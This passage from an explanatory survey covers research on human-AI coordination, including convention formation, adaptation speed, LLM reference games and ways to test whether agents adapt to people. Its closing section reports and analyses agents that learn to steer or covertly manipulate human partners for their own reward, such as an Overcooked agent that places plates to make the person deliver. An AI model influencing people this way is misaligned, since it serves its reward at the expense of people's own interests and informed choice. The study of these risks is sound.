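In the first game, testing its partner slightly lowered ConventionPlay's overall score with fixed partners. When a fixed partner stuck to the worst convention, most other agents gave in within one to three moves, but ConventionPlay held out for three to six.

The gap is widest in the tool game because most of the other agents got stuck there, with each player making noncommittal moves while it waited for the other to choose. All the partners were simulated, so it isn't known whether people would put up with several mismatches while an agent tests them.

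### How fast the agent adapts

An agent can also affect where the pair ends up by how quickly it adjusts, even if it never decides to lead. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested this in a game where each player had their own cost to keep low. The person moved a mouse or a finger to choose a number h, and saw their cost as the height of a bar. The machine chose a number m, and its cost was

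½m² − hm + h².

The machine's best reply to any h is m = h. It moved towards that value at one of seven speeds by gradient descent, taking steps in the direction that lowered its cost.

A simplified example shows why the speed matters. Let the person's cost be ½(h − 2)² + ½m². If the machine barely moves, the person can do nothing about m and chooses h = 2. The machine slowly drifts to m = 2, and the person's cost becomes 2. This is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing alone. If the machine replies instantly, m always equals h. The person's cost is then ½(h − 2)² + ½h², which is lowest at h = 1, where it equals 1. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium with the person as leader, because the person chooses knowing how the machine will reply.

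The 20 people in the experiment followed this pattern. Their choices were not significantly different from the Nash equilibrium at the machine's slowest speed, or from the Stackelberg equilibrium at its fastest. Their costs fell as the machine sped up.

In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) found the same shift in three larger versions of the game, with 30 people in each. When another 30 people could see a map of the costs around their cursor, their choices moved back towards the Nash equilibrium. The map showed costs only for the AI's current position, so it didn't show how the AI would respond.

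How the machine adapts matters as well as how fast. In another experiment by Chasnov and colleagues, the machine tested small changes to its rule for responding to the person, then moved the rule in whichever direction lowered its own cost. The outcome shifted towards the machine's optimum and left the person worse off, even though people were still responding well to the costs they saw.

The players in these experiments had different goals, so the results don't show which speed is best in a cooperative game. In the recipe game, the best speed seems to depend on who knows the better recipe. Suppose the agent starts on B, the partner starts on A and the partner's adaptability is 1/2. Whatever the agent's switching probability q, the pair has a 1/2 chance of matching after each mismatch, so it fails twice on average before it settles. But q does affect which recipe the pair settles on, which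 is B 83% of the time with q = 0.1 and only 36% of the time with q = 0.9. It is therefore better for the agent to adapt slowly if B has the higher payoff, and quickly if the partner has a good reason for making A.

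## What people learn from the agent

An agent can lead only if its partner can learn its convention. People learn conventions quickly and often keep them when the game or the partner changes. Much of the evidence comes from pairs of people, which can serve as a standard for evaluating agents.

### Carrying a convention to a new task

In *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021) had 23 pairs of people play a version of the lever game. The two players sat in separate rooms and couldn't talk. In each of three situations, both chose a lever, and they scored 1 point if they chose the same good one. They saw each other's choice after every try. After five tries, the same pair moved straight on to a second game.

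| Situation | Good levers in the first game | Good levers in the second game |
|---|---|---|
| A | One | One |
| B | Two | Two, but a different pair of levers |
| C | Two | The same two |

Situation A needs no convention, because the rules leave only one good choice, and pairs generally had no trouble with it. In B and C, pairs had to settle on one of two equally good levers, and they scored lower on their first tries in the first game. On the first try of the second game, they did much better in C than in B. General practice would have helped in both, so the difference suggests that people reused their convention in C, where the good options had stayed the same.

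Nobody changed partners, so the study can't show whether people connected the convention with their partner. Perhaps they just got used to a lever and would have pulled it with any partner.

### Keeping the rules apart from the partner's habits

Shih and colleagues built an agent that can reuse what it has learned in the same way. Its network has one task module for the game and a separate partner module for each partner. With partner i in state s, the agent's probability of taking action a is

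π_i(a | s) ∝ g(a | s) · h_i(a | x),

where g is the task module's output, h_i is the partner module's output, and x is a summary of the situation that the task module passes on. The sign ∝ means that the agent rescales the products to add up to 1.

Many different splits between the two modules would give the same policy. Training therefore adds a penalty that pulls the task module towards the agent's average behaviour with all n partners:

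Σ_a | g(a | s) − (1/n) Σ_i π_i(a | s) |.

Suppose the cooks in the recipe game can also make toast, which never scores. Half the training partners make soup and half make salad, so the task module learns probabilities of 0.5 for soup, 0.5 for salad and 0 for toast. With a new partner, the agent keeps this module and adds a blank partner module that gives each dish 1/3. Multiplying the two and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the agent tries soup and salad but never toast. If the partner module later shifts to 0.8 for soup and 0.1 each for salad and toast, the agent makes soup 89% of the time.

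When the game changes, the agent keeps its partner modules and retrains the task module with half of its old partners. It then plays the new game with the other half without first practicing it with them.

The method generally adapted to new partners better than the alternatives in the lever game, a block-placing game and a small version of Hanabi. In the first two games, it also did better with familiar partners on a changed task. All the partners were simulated, although some copied the recorded choices of the 23 human pairs, and the agent always knew which partner it had. Shih and colleagues also assume that a partner's choice in one situation reveals nothing about their choice in another. Someone who always pulls the leftmost good lever would break that assumption, and an agent that looked for such a habit could learn it much faster.

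### Which conventions people follow in Overcooked

Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, looked at the conventions people follow with an agent. They developed CoMeDi, the method mentioned earlier for training a population whose members settle on different conventions. Each new policy π learns to raise

J(π, π) − λ · J(π, π*) + μ · J_M(π, π*),

where π* is the earlier policy that works best with π, and λ and μ are weights. The second term rewards π for scoring badly with π*. On its own, this teaches players to sabotage strangers. A cook might put a plate in an odd place and stop working if the other cook doesn't pick it up.

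The last term, J_M, prevents this. In some practice episodes, the opening moves come from a random mixture of π and π*, and π then has to cooperate with a copy of itself from that point on. π can no longer tell from an ignored plate that the other cook is a stranger, so sabotage loses points when the cook is its own copy.

Sarkar and colleagues trained eight conventions this way, then trained a single agent that learned from all of them. Twenty-five people played two 40-second rounds in each kitchen with this agent and with three others.

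| Agent | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 3.68 | 4.72 |
| CoMeDi without the protection against sabotage | 2.48 | 4.28 |
| Trained with a population that varied its actions | 2.24 | 3.36 |
| Self-play | 2.08 | 3.68 |

CoMeDi significantly outperformed each of the other agents in both kitchens. In Coordination Ring, people also rated it best on every survey question, including whether it followed their lead, was consistent and deserved trust. In that kitchen, an expert human player averaged 3.25 with eight other people, significantly less than CoMeDi (p = 0.045).

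Sarkar and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of the eight conventions people were following at different moments in the games. In Coordination Ring, 20 people mostly followed the first convention, which came from ordinary self-play. Three mostly followed the eighth and two the third, and nobody kept to one convention throughout. In Cramped Room, 16 people mostly followed the fifth convention, eight the second and one the sixth.

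The self-play agent had the lowest score in Coordination Ring even though most people there favoured the self-play convention. Knowing the usual convention apparently isn't enough if the agent can't cope when people depart from it. But the classifier used only games played with the CoMeDi agent, so some people may have learned their convention from that agent.

### Learning about one partner and about partners in general

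Psychologists use reference games to study how people form conventions. In these games, a speaker describes one of several pictures and a listener picks it out. The pictures are often tangrams, figures that are made of simple shapes and have no agreed names. A speaker might start with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and shorten this to "martini" after three to six repetitions. If a new listener takes over, the speaker goes back to a longer description.

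Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, explain both changes with a hierarchical Bayesian model. A person has beliefs about what words mean to this partner, φ_k, and about what they mean to people in general, Θ. After a series of exchanges D_k with partner k, the person updates both at once:

P(φ_k, Θ | D_k) ∝ P(D_k | φ_k) · P(φ_k | Θ) · P(Θ).

General beliefs supply the starting point for each new partner, and each partner's behaviour slightly changes the general beliefs.

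Suppose each cook in the recipe game always makes one dish, and a person starts out considering every possible share of soup cooks equally likely. After meeting one soup cook, the person should expect the next cook to make soup with probability 2/3, whether they played one episode with the first cook or a hundred, because they have still seen only one cook. After three soup cooks in a row, the probability is 4/5. Experience with several partners therefore changes what a person expects from strangers much more than long experience with one.

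### How a name gets shorter

The same model explains why descriptions get shorter. Suppose there are two figures, and the speaker could call the target "martini", "stand" or both. The speaker thinks each word has a 55% chance of meaning the target to this listener and a 45% chance of meaning the other figure.

If the speaker uses one word, it misleads the listener 45% of the time. If the speaker uses both, they mislead the listener only when both point to the wrong figure, which has probability 0.45², or about 20%. About half the time the words conflict, and the listener has to guess. The speaker weighs these risks against the effort of a longer message:

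value = 0.76 · E[log(chance that the listener picks the target)] − 0.24 · (number of words).

The weight of 0.24 comes from Hawkins and colleagues' simulation. Suppose also that a misled listener still picks the target 1% of the time. The logarithm makes misleading the listener (log 0.01 = −4.6) much worse than leaving them to guess (log 0.5 = −0.7). If the speaker uses both words and the listener keeps picking correctly, Bayes' rule gives:

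| Correct picks so far | Chance that "martini" means the target | Value of one word | Value of two words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | −1.82 | −1.45 |
| 1 | 77% | −1.05 | −0.73 |
| 2 | 85% | −0.76 | −0.64 |
| 3 | 91% | −0.55 | −0.58 |

After the listener picks correctly three times, a one-word description is the better choice. If the speaker happens to choose "martini" and the listener picks correctly again, the evidence for that word grows and the pair keeps using it. If the listener keeps making mistakes, the speaker's confidence doesn't rise and the description stays long. The model also fits an older finding that Hawkins and colleagues cite, in which people who repeatedly described figures for an imagined listener did not shorten their descriptions.

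### A test with three partners in a row

Hawkins and colleagues tested the hierarchical model with 92 people in 23 groups of four. Each person played with the other three members in turn, describing the same four tangrams by text chat. The model predicts that people will lengthen their descriptions when they change partners, but that these first descriptions will get shorter with each new partner. People who treated all partners as one would instead use the short names straight away with a new partner, while people who learned about each partner separately would start from a full description every time.

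As the hierarchical model predicts, people's descriptions got shorter as they kept playing with the same partner and longer again when the partner changed. Their first descriptions also got shorter from one partner to the next. All three effects were significant.

People can also extend a convention to things they have not yet named together. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025) tested this with 163 pairs, using ten new tangrams that resembled the old ones to varying degrees. Pairs selectively shortened their messages for figures they had already discussed, so fatigue can't explain the shortening.

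All the players in both studies were people. Someone who learns an AI agent's convention might expect it from other agents but not from people. Hawkins and colleagues note that their model could include separate communities of partners, which would allow for this difference.

### Shorthand between people and language models

Language models did not at first develop this kind of shorthand on their own. In *Talk Less, Interact Better*, Hua and Artzi (2024) tested five models that can read images. GPT-4 learned to follow recorded shorthand almost as well as human listeners. But when GPT-4, Gemini and Claude were the speakers, they wrote longer descriptions as the game went on. When told to shorten them, they did, but they kept introducing new words, which gave the listener more to work out. They produced short, stable names only when the instructions described exactly that behaviour.

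More recent models can form conventions with copies of themselves but still struggle to form them with people. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs describe ten tangrams five times each, swapping roles every turn. The table compares the first and last rounds.

| Pair | Correct picks | Words per description |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% → 93% | 20 → 6 |
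| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% → 99% | 58 → 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% → about 70% | About 30 in the last round |

People mostly used analogies, such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 mostly described shapes. People often proposed a short name that GPT-5 did not adopt. When GPT-5 described a figure to a person, it was no more likely to reuse its wording after a success than after a failure.

Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to use short analogies and to shorten them over time. Its messages became as short as those in human pairs, and accuracy improved slightly, but mixed pairs still made significantly more mistakes than human pairs.

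Repeated wording between two copies of a model isn't necessarily a convention. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) points out that it may come from the task's vocabulary and the model's usual style. Jones and colleagues argue that their GPT-5 pairs did form conventions, because two copies that already shared a code would not have started at 56%.

In a similar game with pictures of baskets, GPT-5.2 became harder for people to understand. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, let pairs chat freely over four rounds. Accuracy rose by 4 percentage points per round when both players were people, but fell by 15 points per round when GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person. GPT-5.2 shortened its descriptions about as fast as human speakers did, but it reused less and less of its earlier wording, which may be why people had trouble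 following it.

The results may not hold for models that have more time to reason. GPT-5 ran at a low reasoning setting, and GPT-5.2 ran with reasoning off so it could reply quickly.

Training can teach a model to form shorthand. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) used television scripts, in which characters naturally shorten repeated references, to train models. One trained model shortened its messages by 26% over a game, from 42 characters to 31, while people's messages fell to 17 characters. The human figure excludes the 35.5% of games in which people kept changing their wording, which the researchers attributed to misread instructions.

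Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained a speaker model to shorten its messages without examples of human shorthand. The model wrote four descriptions of an image, and training favoured the shortest one that a listener model understood. With human listeners, the trained speaker shortened its messages by 41% for photographs and 29% for tangrams, while listeners became more accurate. Messages became 7% longer when training rewarded only success, and a simulated listener's accuracy was close to chance when training rewarded only brevity. The model always spoke and the person always listened, so the study did not test whether the model would adopt a name that the person proposed.

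### A predictable agent or one that keeps adjusting

A person can learn an agent's habits more easily if the agent is predictable than if it keeps adjusting. Suppose the agent and its partner are cooks who have settled on soup, and the partner then makes salad. The partner may normally copy the agent's last recipe and have slipped this time, or may have switched to salad permanently. The table shows how many episodes the pair loses under three rules.

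| Agent's rule | A copying partner slips once | The partner changes for good |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the partner's last recipe | All later episodes | 1 |
| Never change | 1 | All later episodes |
| Change after two mismatches in a row | 1 | 2 |

When the agent reacts at once, a single slip leaves the partners swapping recipes endlessly. The third rule does little harm in either case. It resembles a definition of co-learning that *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) takes from earlier work. Under that definition, partners alternate between adapting to each other and continuing what works.

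Needless changes can make cooperation harder, even between people. Vaduguru and colleagues found that listeners took longer to respond to human speakers who kept changing their descriptions. One person who played Overcooked with the CoMeDi agent complained that it would break up a rhythm they had established. Sarkar and colleagues explain that the agent has no memory, so it can drop a convention it followed earlier in the same game.

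Predictability doesn't help if the agent's habits are bad or hard to work around. One person called the self-play agent consistently bad. Its score was 78% of CoMeDi's in Cramped Room but only 57% in Coordination Ring, where conventions matter more. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that people can adapt quickly in Cramped Room because the agents' movements there are easy to learn.

Li and colleagues' fortress game provides the most direct comparison. People who played shooter did better with the adaptive bait than with a fixed one at first, but about equally well once they had learned the fixed bait's habits. They did much worse with a bait that changed policy at random for every game. The fixed and random baits drew on the same library of policies, so the frequent changes themselves probably made the random bait harder to play with. Adjusting to the person may therefore matter most in a short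 series, when people have little time to learn how the agent plays.

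## Testing whether the agent adapts to people

In the fortress game, people paired with a bait whose behavior was fixed caught up with the adaptive agent's teams just by learning the bait's habits. A rising score is therefore weak evidence that an agent adapts. The score may rise because the person is learning the game, such as its controls and recipes, because the person is learning how the agent plays, or because the agent is learning how the person plays.

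In the recipe game, the score alone doesn't show which partner adapted. Suppose an agent always makes soup, and a person guesses once and then copies it. They average 0.5 points in the first episode and 1 in every later one. The scores are the same if the roles are swapped, so that the agent learns to copy the person.

A flat score can be just as misleading. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) had 23 people play 20 episodes in a copy of Cramped Room with an agent whose policy never changed. The score did not change significantly, but people gradually delivered more of the dishes themselves. The agent could do most of the work alone, which probably hid their learning. Eighteen pairs of people, who had to work out a division of labour from scratch, improved steadily.

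### Four comparisons

A test that separates the three kinds of learning needs two kinds of agent. A fresh agent has a blank memory, as at the start of a series, and a practised one remembers its partner. The test makes four comparisons:

1. **Wipe the memory.** Assign people at random to the normal agent or to an identical one whose memory the program clears after every episode. If the agent also updates its weights during play, the program must restore those too.
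2. **Swap partners midway.** Have another group begin with a second agent that follows different conventions. Halfway through, move these people to a fresh copy of the first agent. They have practised the game as much as everyone else but don't know this agent.
3. **Pair the practised person with a fresh agent** at the end of the series.
4. **Pair the practised agent with a new person**, keeping its memory of the old one.

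Here is an example with invented numbers. Each series lasts ten episodes, and the swap comes after the fifth. The table compares average scores with the first agent.

| Situation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Episode 1: person and agent both new | 40 |
| Episode 6: person practised with the other agent | 50 |
| Episode 6: person practised with this agent, memory wiped | 65 |
| Episode 6: person practised with this agent, memory kept | 85 |

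The normal pairs have gained 45 points since the first episode, rising from 40 to 85. Practice at the game accounts for 10 of those points, since people gain that much even without having played with this agent. People's knowledge of the agent's habits adds 15, and the agent's memory adds the other 20. Reporting only the total gain would make the agent's contribution look more than twice as large as what its memory added.

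By episode 10 the normal pairs score 95. When these people play with a fresh copy of the agent, the score drops to 70, so the pair still depends on what the agent remembers. If the score had stayed at 95, the agent's memory would no longer matter, perhaps because the person had adopted the agent's convention. The practised agent and a new person score 35, slightly below the 40 that two newcomers achieve. The agent's memory is specific to its old partner and makes it play slightly worse with someone else. A score well above 40 would instead suggest that it had learned something about people in general, or about the game.

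The split is only approximate. An agent with a wiped memory starts every episode the same way, so people may learn its habits faster than those of the normal agent. In that case, 20 points is an underestimate of the memory's value. The second agent also has to differ enough from the first. If both always circle the kitchen clockwise, knowledge of that habit will look like knowledge of the game.

Memory can also raise the score without containing anything about the person. An agent might remember that it has been making soup and keep making it, which helps a partner who follows its lead. To check, researchers can have two equally practised people swap agents, with the agents' memories intact. Both people know the game and the agent, but each agent now remembers the wrong person. If the scores do not drop, the agents were not relying on anything particular to their partners.

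Researchers can also count how many episodes the pair needs to recover after a swap. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) similarly measures how many rounds a player needs to recover after the other player switches strategy. With people, recovery time still reflects both players' learning unless researchers also put a wiped agent through the same swap. Adaptation regret, the total points missed during recovery, has the same problem.

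The human studies described so far only partly test whether the agent adapts to people. The fortress study came closest, because its fixed agent showed how much people could gain when the agent did not adapt. Biswas and colleagues compared how scores rose with two different agents, NestRL and PACE, rather than with one agent with and without its memory. In the TALENTS study, people did not play a series of games with the same agent.

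### What simulated partners can show

A simulated partner with a fixed policy learns nothing, so any rise in the score over a series must come from the agent. Researchers can also give every agent the same partner, clear either player's memory at any point, and repeat each swap thousands of times. If an agent does no better with its memory than without it under these conditions, researchers have little reason to expect that memory will help it with people.

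Success with simulated partners is weaker evidence that an agent adapts to people. Tests with a fixed partner can't show what happens when both players change at once. A simulated partner that does adapt follows a rule that the designers chose or trained, so it may not adapt as a person would. If the same process produced the training and test partners, a high score may show only that the agent has learned to play with partners of that kind.

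Models that imitate recorded human play are closer to people, and they can rank agents correctly. Zhang and colleagues tested their agent with such models before testing it with people, and it had the highest average score in both tests. But an imitation model usually keeps playing like the people in the recordings, while a person gets used to the agent. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (2025) observes that human-AI teams often succeed only after the people, but not the AI, have adapted. A test with a partner who can't adapt would miss that success. The paper also calls it an open question whether language models can reliably stand in for people.

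### How many people and how many episodes

People differ in skill, so a study needs enough of them for those differences to average out. A common rule of thumb for comparing two separate groups is

n ≈ 16 · (σ / d)²,

where n is the number of people in each group, σ is the standard deviation of people's scores, and d is the true difference between the groups. This gives about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

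If σ is 25 in the invented example, detecting the 20-point benefit of memory takes 25 people per group, and detecting a 10-point benefit takes 100. Many of the co-adaptation studies in Kumar and colleagues' review had fewer than 50 participants in total, and some had ten or fewer. Studies of that size can detect large effects, but a result of "no significant difference" in one of them is weak evidence that there is no effect.

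Extra episodes can't replace extra people. Say that the standard deviation of 25 combines lasting differences between people (20) with variation from one episode to the next (15), since 20² + 15² = 25². Averaging ten episodes per person reduces only the second part:

σ = √(20² + 15²/10) ≈ 20.6.

Detecting a 10-point difference now takes 68 people per group instead of 100. Even with unlimited episodes, it would take 64. The tag study's analysis apparently treated episodes as independent, which overlooks this minimum number of people.

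A study needs fewer people if each of them plays with every agent, because lasting differences in skill then largely cancel out, but people carry over what they learned with the first agent. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, by Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), 29 people played three games with one ready-made agent and then three with another. Scores were significantly higher in the second set, which the researchers attribute to human learning. Since everyone had just changed partners, the rise suggests that much of this learning was about the game. Varying the order of the agents, as this study did, keeps practice from favouring either one on average, but it doesn't prevent experience with one agent from helping or hurting play with the next.

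A result applies only to series with about as many episodes as were tested. If the fortress study had stopped after game 8, it would not have shown people with the fixed bait catching up. Stopping early can also hide a benefit, which may have happened when people played only eight rounds with CooT.

### Whether the players depend on each other

A high score may not come from working together, even when the agent's memory clearly improves it. In many Overcooked kitchens, one competent cook can make and deliver soup alone, so two cooks who ignore each other can score well as long as they don't collide.

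In *Who Is Helping Whom?* (2025), Biswas and colleagues measure cooperation by how much the players rely on each other's actions. They describe each action by the conditions it requires and the changes it makes. One player depends on the other when their action requires a condition that the other created. For example, if the agent puts an onion on the counter and the person picks it up, the person's action depends on the agent's. Counting these links in both directions shows how much each player helps the other.

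The researchers paired leading Overcooked agents with models of human players. They found very little interdependence in any of the teams, and higher-scoring teams were not necessarily more interdependent. Training on the score alone helps explain this. Early in training, an agent gains nothing by leaving an onion on the counter unless its partner already knows to pick it up, but it gets closer to a reward by carrying the onion to the pot itself. The agents can therefore settle into working alone before they discover a better way to share the work.

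Working separately may be the fastest method in some kitchens, so low interdependence isn't always a fault. An agent can also adapt without handing anything over, for instance by using whichever pot the person leaves free. Passing the same onion back and forth can inflate a simple count of handovers. The measure is most useful when it counts only handovers that end in a delivered dish and is reported alongside the score.

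Another remedy is to choose kitchens where solo work can't score well, as *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) does with three layouts: Forced Coordination, Asymmetric Advantages, and Pipeline, where the work passes through a sequence of stages. But when walls force the cooks to hand things over, the handovers aren't evidence that the agent chose to cooperate. These kitchens also may not require the agent to respond differently to different people. Gessler and colleagues recommend against relying on any single game.

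ChefBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, is meant to be a harder test. In *From Following to Leading*, Benjamin Li (2026) describes it as an extended version of Overcooked with richer coordination problems, which people play in real time in a web browser. It includes recordings of 147 games between people. Players used a far wider variety of strategies than in earlier versions of Overcooked, and Li reports a substantial and persistent performance gap between human teams and agent teams.

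That variety is valuable because an agent has little need to adapt if everyone plays alike. Human teams also provide a standard that comparing agents with each other doesn't, since the best of several agents may still be a poor partner. But the gap alone doesn't show whether the agents are worse at adapting or just worse at cooking. The recordings can help designers build more realistic simulated partners, but the people in them can't respond to a new agent.

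### Why ratings and scores disagree

Researchers often ask people how well the agent adapted or whether they trusted it. The answers matter because people may stop using an agent they dislike. But the answers don't measure the same thing as the score, because a player sees individual moves and has to guess what the score would have been with a different partner.

A 2021 Hanabi study compared SmartBot, an agent with hand-written rules, with an agent trained by Other-Play, a method meant to prevent the arbitrary conventions that self-play produces. Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but people preferred SmartBot, trusted it more and felt that it understood them better. Three people reached 24 points out of 25 in a game with the Other-Play agent, and all three strongly preferred SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35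 with SmartBot.

Novices rated the two agents about equally, but experienced players rated Other-Play much lower. It sometimes ignored their hints, and one player said there was no longer any point in giving them. Low mental effort would normally look like a good result, but some people reported it with Other-Play because they had given up on working with it.

In a newer, larger study by the same group, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), 241 people played four games with one Hanabi agent and four with another, chosen from eight. The researchers left out the first game with each agent and combined six survey answers into a teamwork rating. The correlation between the team's score and this rating was 0.35, so the score accounted for about 12% of the variation in ratings. Excluding an agent that played at random, which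 did badly on both measures, lowered the correlation to 0.20 and the share of variation accounted for to about 4%.

Agents trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings, even though they had learned by themselves. Obvious mistakes seem to matter more. Players could press a button whenever they found a move questionable, and of the presses that followed a card the agent had played, 43% were for a card already known to be unplayable. Agents that more often discarded a card known to be playable also had lower ratings, with an estimated drop of 9 points on a 35-point scale for each extra percentage point of such discards. But only the random agent made this mistake at least 1% of the time when playing with other agents, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

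The same gap affects ratings of adaptability. Zhang and colleagues' participants rated how well each agent adapted after one short game, and rated the winning agent lowest for frustration and interference. An agent that stays out of the way may feel adaptive even if it treats everyone alike. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) offers two more careful questionnaires, tested with 409 people across three studies. One measures how cooperative the partner seemed during a single task, and the other measures the sense of being a team, which can build up over many tasks. Giving both at several points in a series would show how a person's view of the agent changes, though neither measures what the cooperation achieves.

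### A checklist for claims of adaptation

- Does the agent keep anything from one episode to the next? If not, it can adapt only within an episode.
- Did the researchers compare it with the same agent after wiping its memory, or only with other agents?
- What happened to the score when the agent got a new partner, and when the person got a fresh agent?
- Did real people take part? If the partners were simulated, could they adapt, and did they come from the same process as the training partners?
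- How many people played, and does the analysis treat each person, rather than each episode, as one independent observation?
- Was the series long enough for people to get used to the agents that don't adapt?
- Could one player have earned most of the score alone?
- Does the claim rest on scores or on ratings, and do the two agree?

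## When influence on a person becomes harmful

An agent that leads its partner to a higher-scoring recipe helps them only if the score reflects what they want. Designers write the scoring rules and may leave out one of the person's preferences, such as a dislike of onions. The agent can then get a higher score by changing how the person plays, while leaving the person worse off.

### From reward to harmful steering

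The argument that this can happen has three premises:

1. The person changes how they play in response to the agent.
2. The agent learns to maximise its total reward over a series of episodes.
3. That reward differs from what the person wants.

If all three conditions hold, the policy that earns the most reward may move the person to a way of playing that raises the reward but does not benefit them. This can happen without any designer intending it. For example, LILI learned to steer its partner even though its objective had no term for influence.

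The lead-or-follow example shows the problem if the partner's preferences no longer match the agent's score. As before, the agent scores 8 for matching on recipe A, 10 for matching on B and 0 for a mismatch. The partner starts on A, switches with probability 0.8 after each mismatch, and has ten episodes left to play. But now a match on A is worth 12 to the partner, while a match on B is still worth 10.

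| Agent's policy | Agent's score | Worth to a person who values A at 8 | Worth to a person who values A at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make A every time | 80 | 80 | 120 |
| Insist on B | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |

The agent insists on B with either person because its own scores are the same with both, and it gains 7.5 points each time. The person who values A at 8 also gains 7.5 points, but the person who values A at 12 loses 32.5. A designer who looks only at the agent's score can't tell the two cases apart. It is still reasonable for the person to give in, because while the agent insists on B, choosing B brings them 10 points and choosing A brings them nothing.

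The harm disappears if any premise fails. With a partner who never switched, the agent would score 0 by insisting, so it would make A. An agent that cared only about the current episode would take the 8 points available now. An agent that received 12 points for A would have no reason to leave it.

The loss also falls on the people who are easiest to work with. If the partner's adaptability were 0.2, insisting would earn the agent only 55.4 points, so an agent that estimates adaptability would follow a stubborn person, who gets the full 120 points, and lead an accommodating one, who gets 87.5.

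### A definition without the person's interests

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, define influence by comparing two robot policies. The robot starts with a policy π_R, and the person has a baseline policy π_H. A new robot policy π_R′ is influential if

- it has a higher expected total reward for the robot than π_R, and
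- the person follows a policy other than π_H when interacting with it.

The definition of influence does not depend on the person's interests, even though the framework gives the person their own reward function. Insisting on B counts as influence whether the person values A at 8 or at 12.

That is acceptable for a neutral term, since a definition of influence need not also settle whether the influence is good. It becomes a problem when an experiment treats more influence as a better result. The paper's running example is an autonomous car that keeps an aggressive driver to a safe speed. In the driving experiments, the car's reward at each moment was

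r = −v − 10 · [collision],

where v is the speed of the person's car and the bracket is 1 if the cars collide and 0 otherwise. The formula contains no speed limit. The car earns more the slower the person drives, all the way down to a standstill, and more still if they reverse. The participants, meanwhile, saw a score that rose with their own progress along the road.

### Teaching, coordinating, steering and manipulating

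Whether influence is acceptable depends on what the person knows and what they get out of it. Four cases from the kitchen illustrate this.

| | What the agent does | Does the person know? | Who gains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Shows a quicker way to plate soup, which the person goes on using with other partners | Yes | The person, even after the agent has gone |
| Coordinating | Keeps making soup until the person joins in, when soup and salad suit both players equally | Yes | Both, while they play together |
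| Steering | Keeps making B until the person gives up A | They can see it insisting, but perhaps not why | The agent, and the person only if B suits them too |
| Manipulating | Hides the ingredients for A, so that the person thinks only B is possible | No | The agent, usually at the person's expense |

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe manipulation along four axes, which amount to four questions about a system:

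- **Incentive:** would changing the person have raised the system's reward during training?
- **Intent:** does the system behave as if it were planning the change, or did the change come about by accident? This makes no claim that the system has a mind.
- **Covertness:** how far is the person unaware of the way the system is trying to change them?
- **Harm:** is the person worse off than if the system had not acted?

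Manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion mainly in that the person doesn't know about the influence. People who do know about it have been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. By this test, an agent that openly insists on B against a person's wishes is coercing them. It leaves their judgement intact but removes every other option.

People can manipulate others without lying. For example, someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can tell them about real recent crashes. It is also unclear how much a person must be unaware of for influence to count as manipulation. They may see an action but miss its purpose, or not know how the system learned to do it, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that one answer fits every situation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on how the law should define manipulation, similarly treats covertness as a good proxy that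 sometimes backfires, and also considers incentives and intent.

### Tactics that nobody demonstrated

An agent can learn to steer people from recordings of people who never tried to steer anyone. Hong and colleagues trained the Overcooked agent that blocked its partner's way to the onions, and another that received double reward for a soup if the person delivered it. The people were following the standard rules, which give the same reward whoever delivers. The agent learned to leave a plate on the counter beside the person and go to fetch ingredients. In one game, the person dropped the onion they were carrying and plated the soup.

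No recorded game contained this tactic, but some contained parts of it. In some games, a player put down a plate they had picked up by mistake, and in others, a player picked up a plate that happened to be close. Reinforcement learning combined the two by working backwards from the reward. A delivery by the person earns the bonus, so a plate within the person's reach is valuable, and so is putting one there. A designer therefore can't prevent steering just by removing examples of it from the data.

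Whether this influence was teaching or harm depends on what the bonus represents. If it stands for a benefit that the person would also care about, the agent is coaching someone who lacks information, but if it matters only to the agent, the person gave up their own plan for nothing. The reported results are scores under the agent's reward, so we can't tell from them which is true. Hong and colleagues call influence "a double-edged sword" and warn about agents that improve people's play under the wrong objective.

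The evidence that people changed is reasonable but not strong. The agent earned much more reward in the last 100 timesteps of a game than in the first 100, but some of that rise would occur in any game because the first soup takes time to prepare. The comparison with a program that always fetched onions, described earlier, is better evidence.

### People who learn to resist

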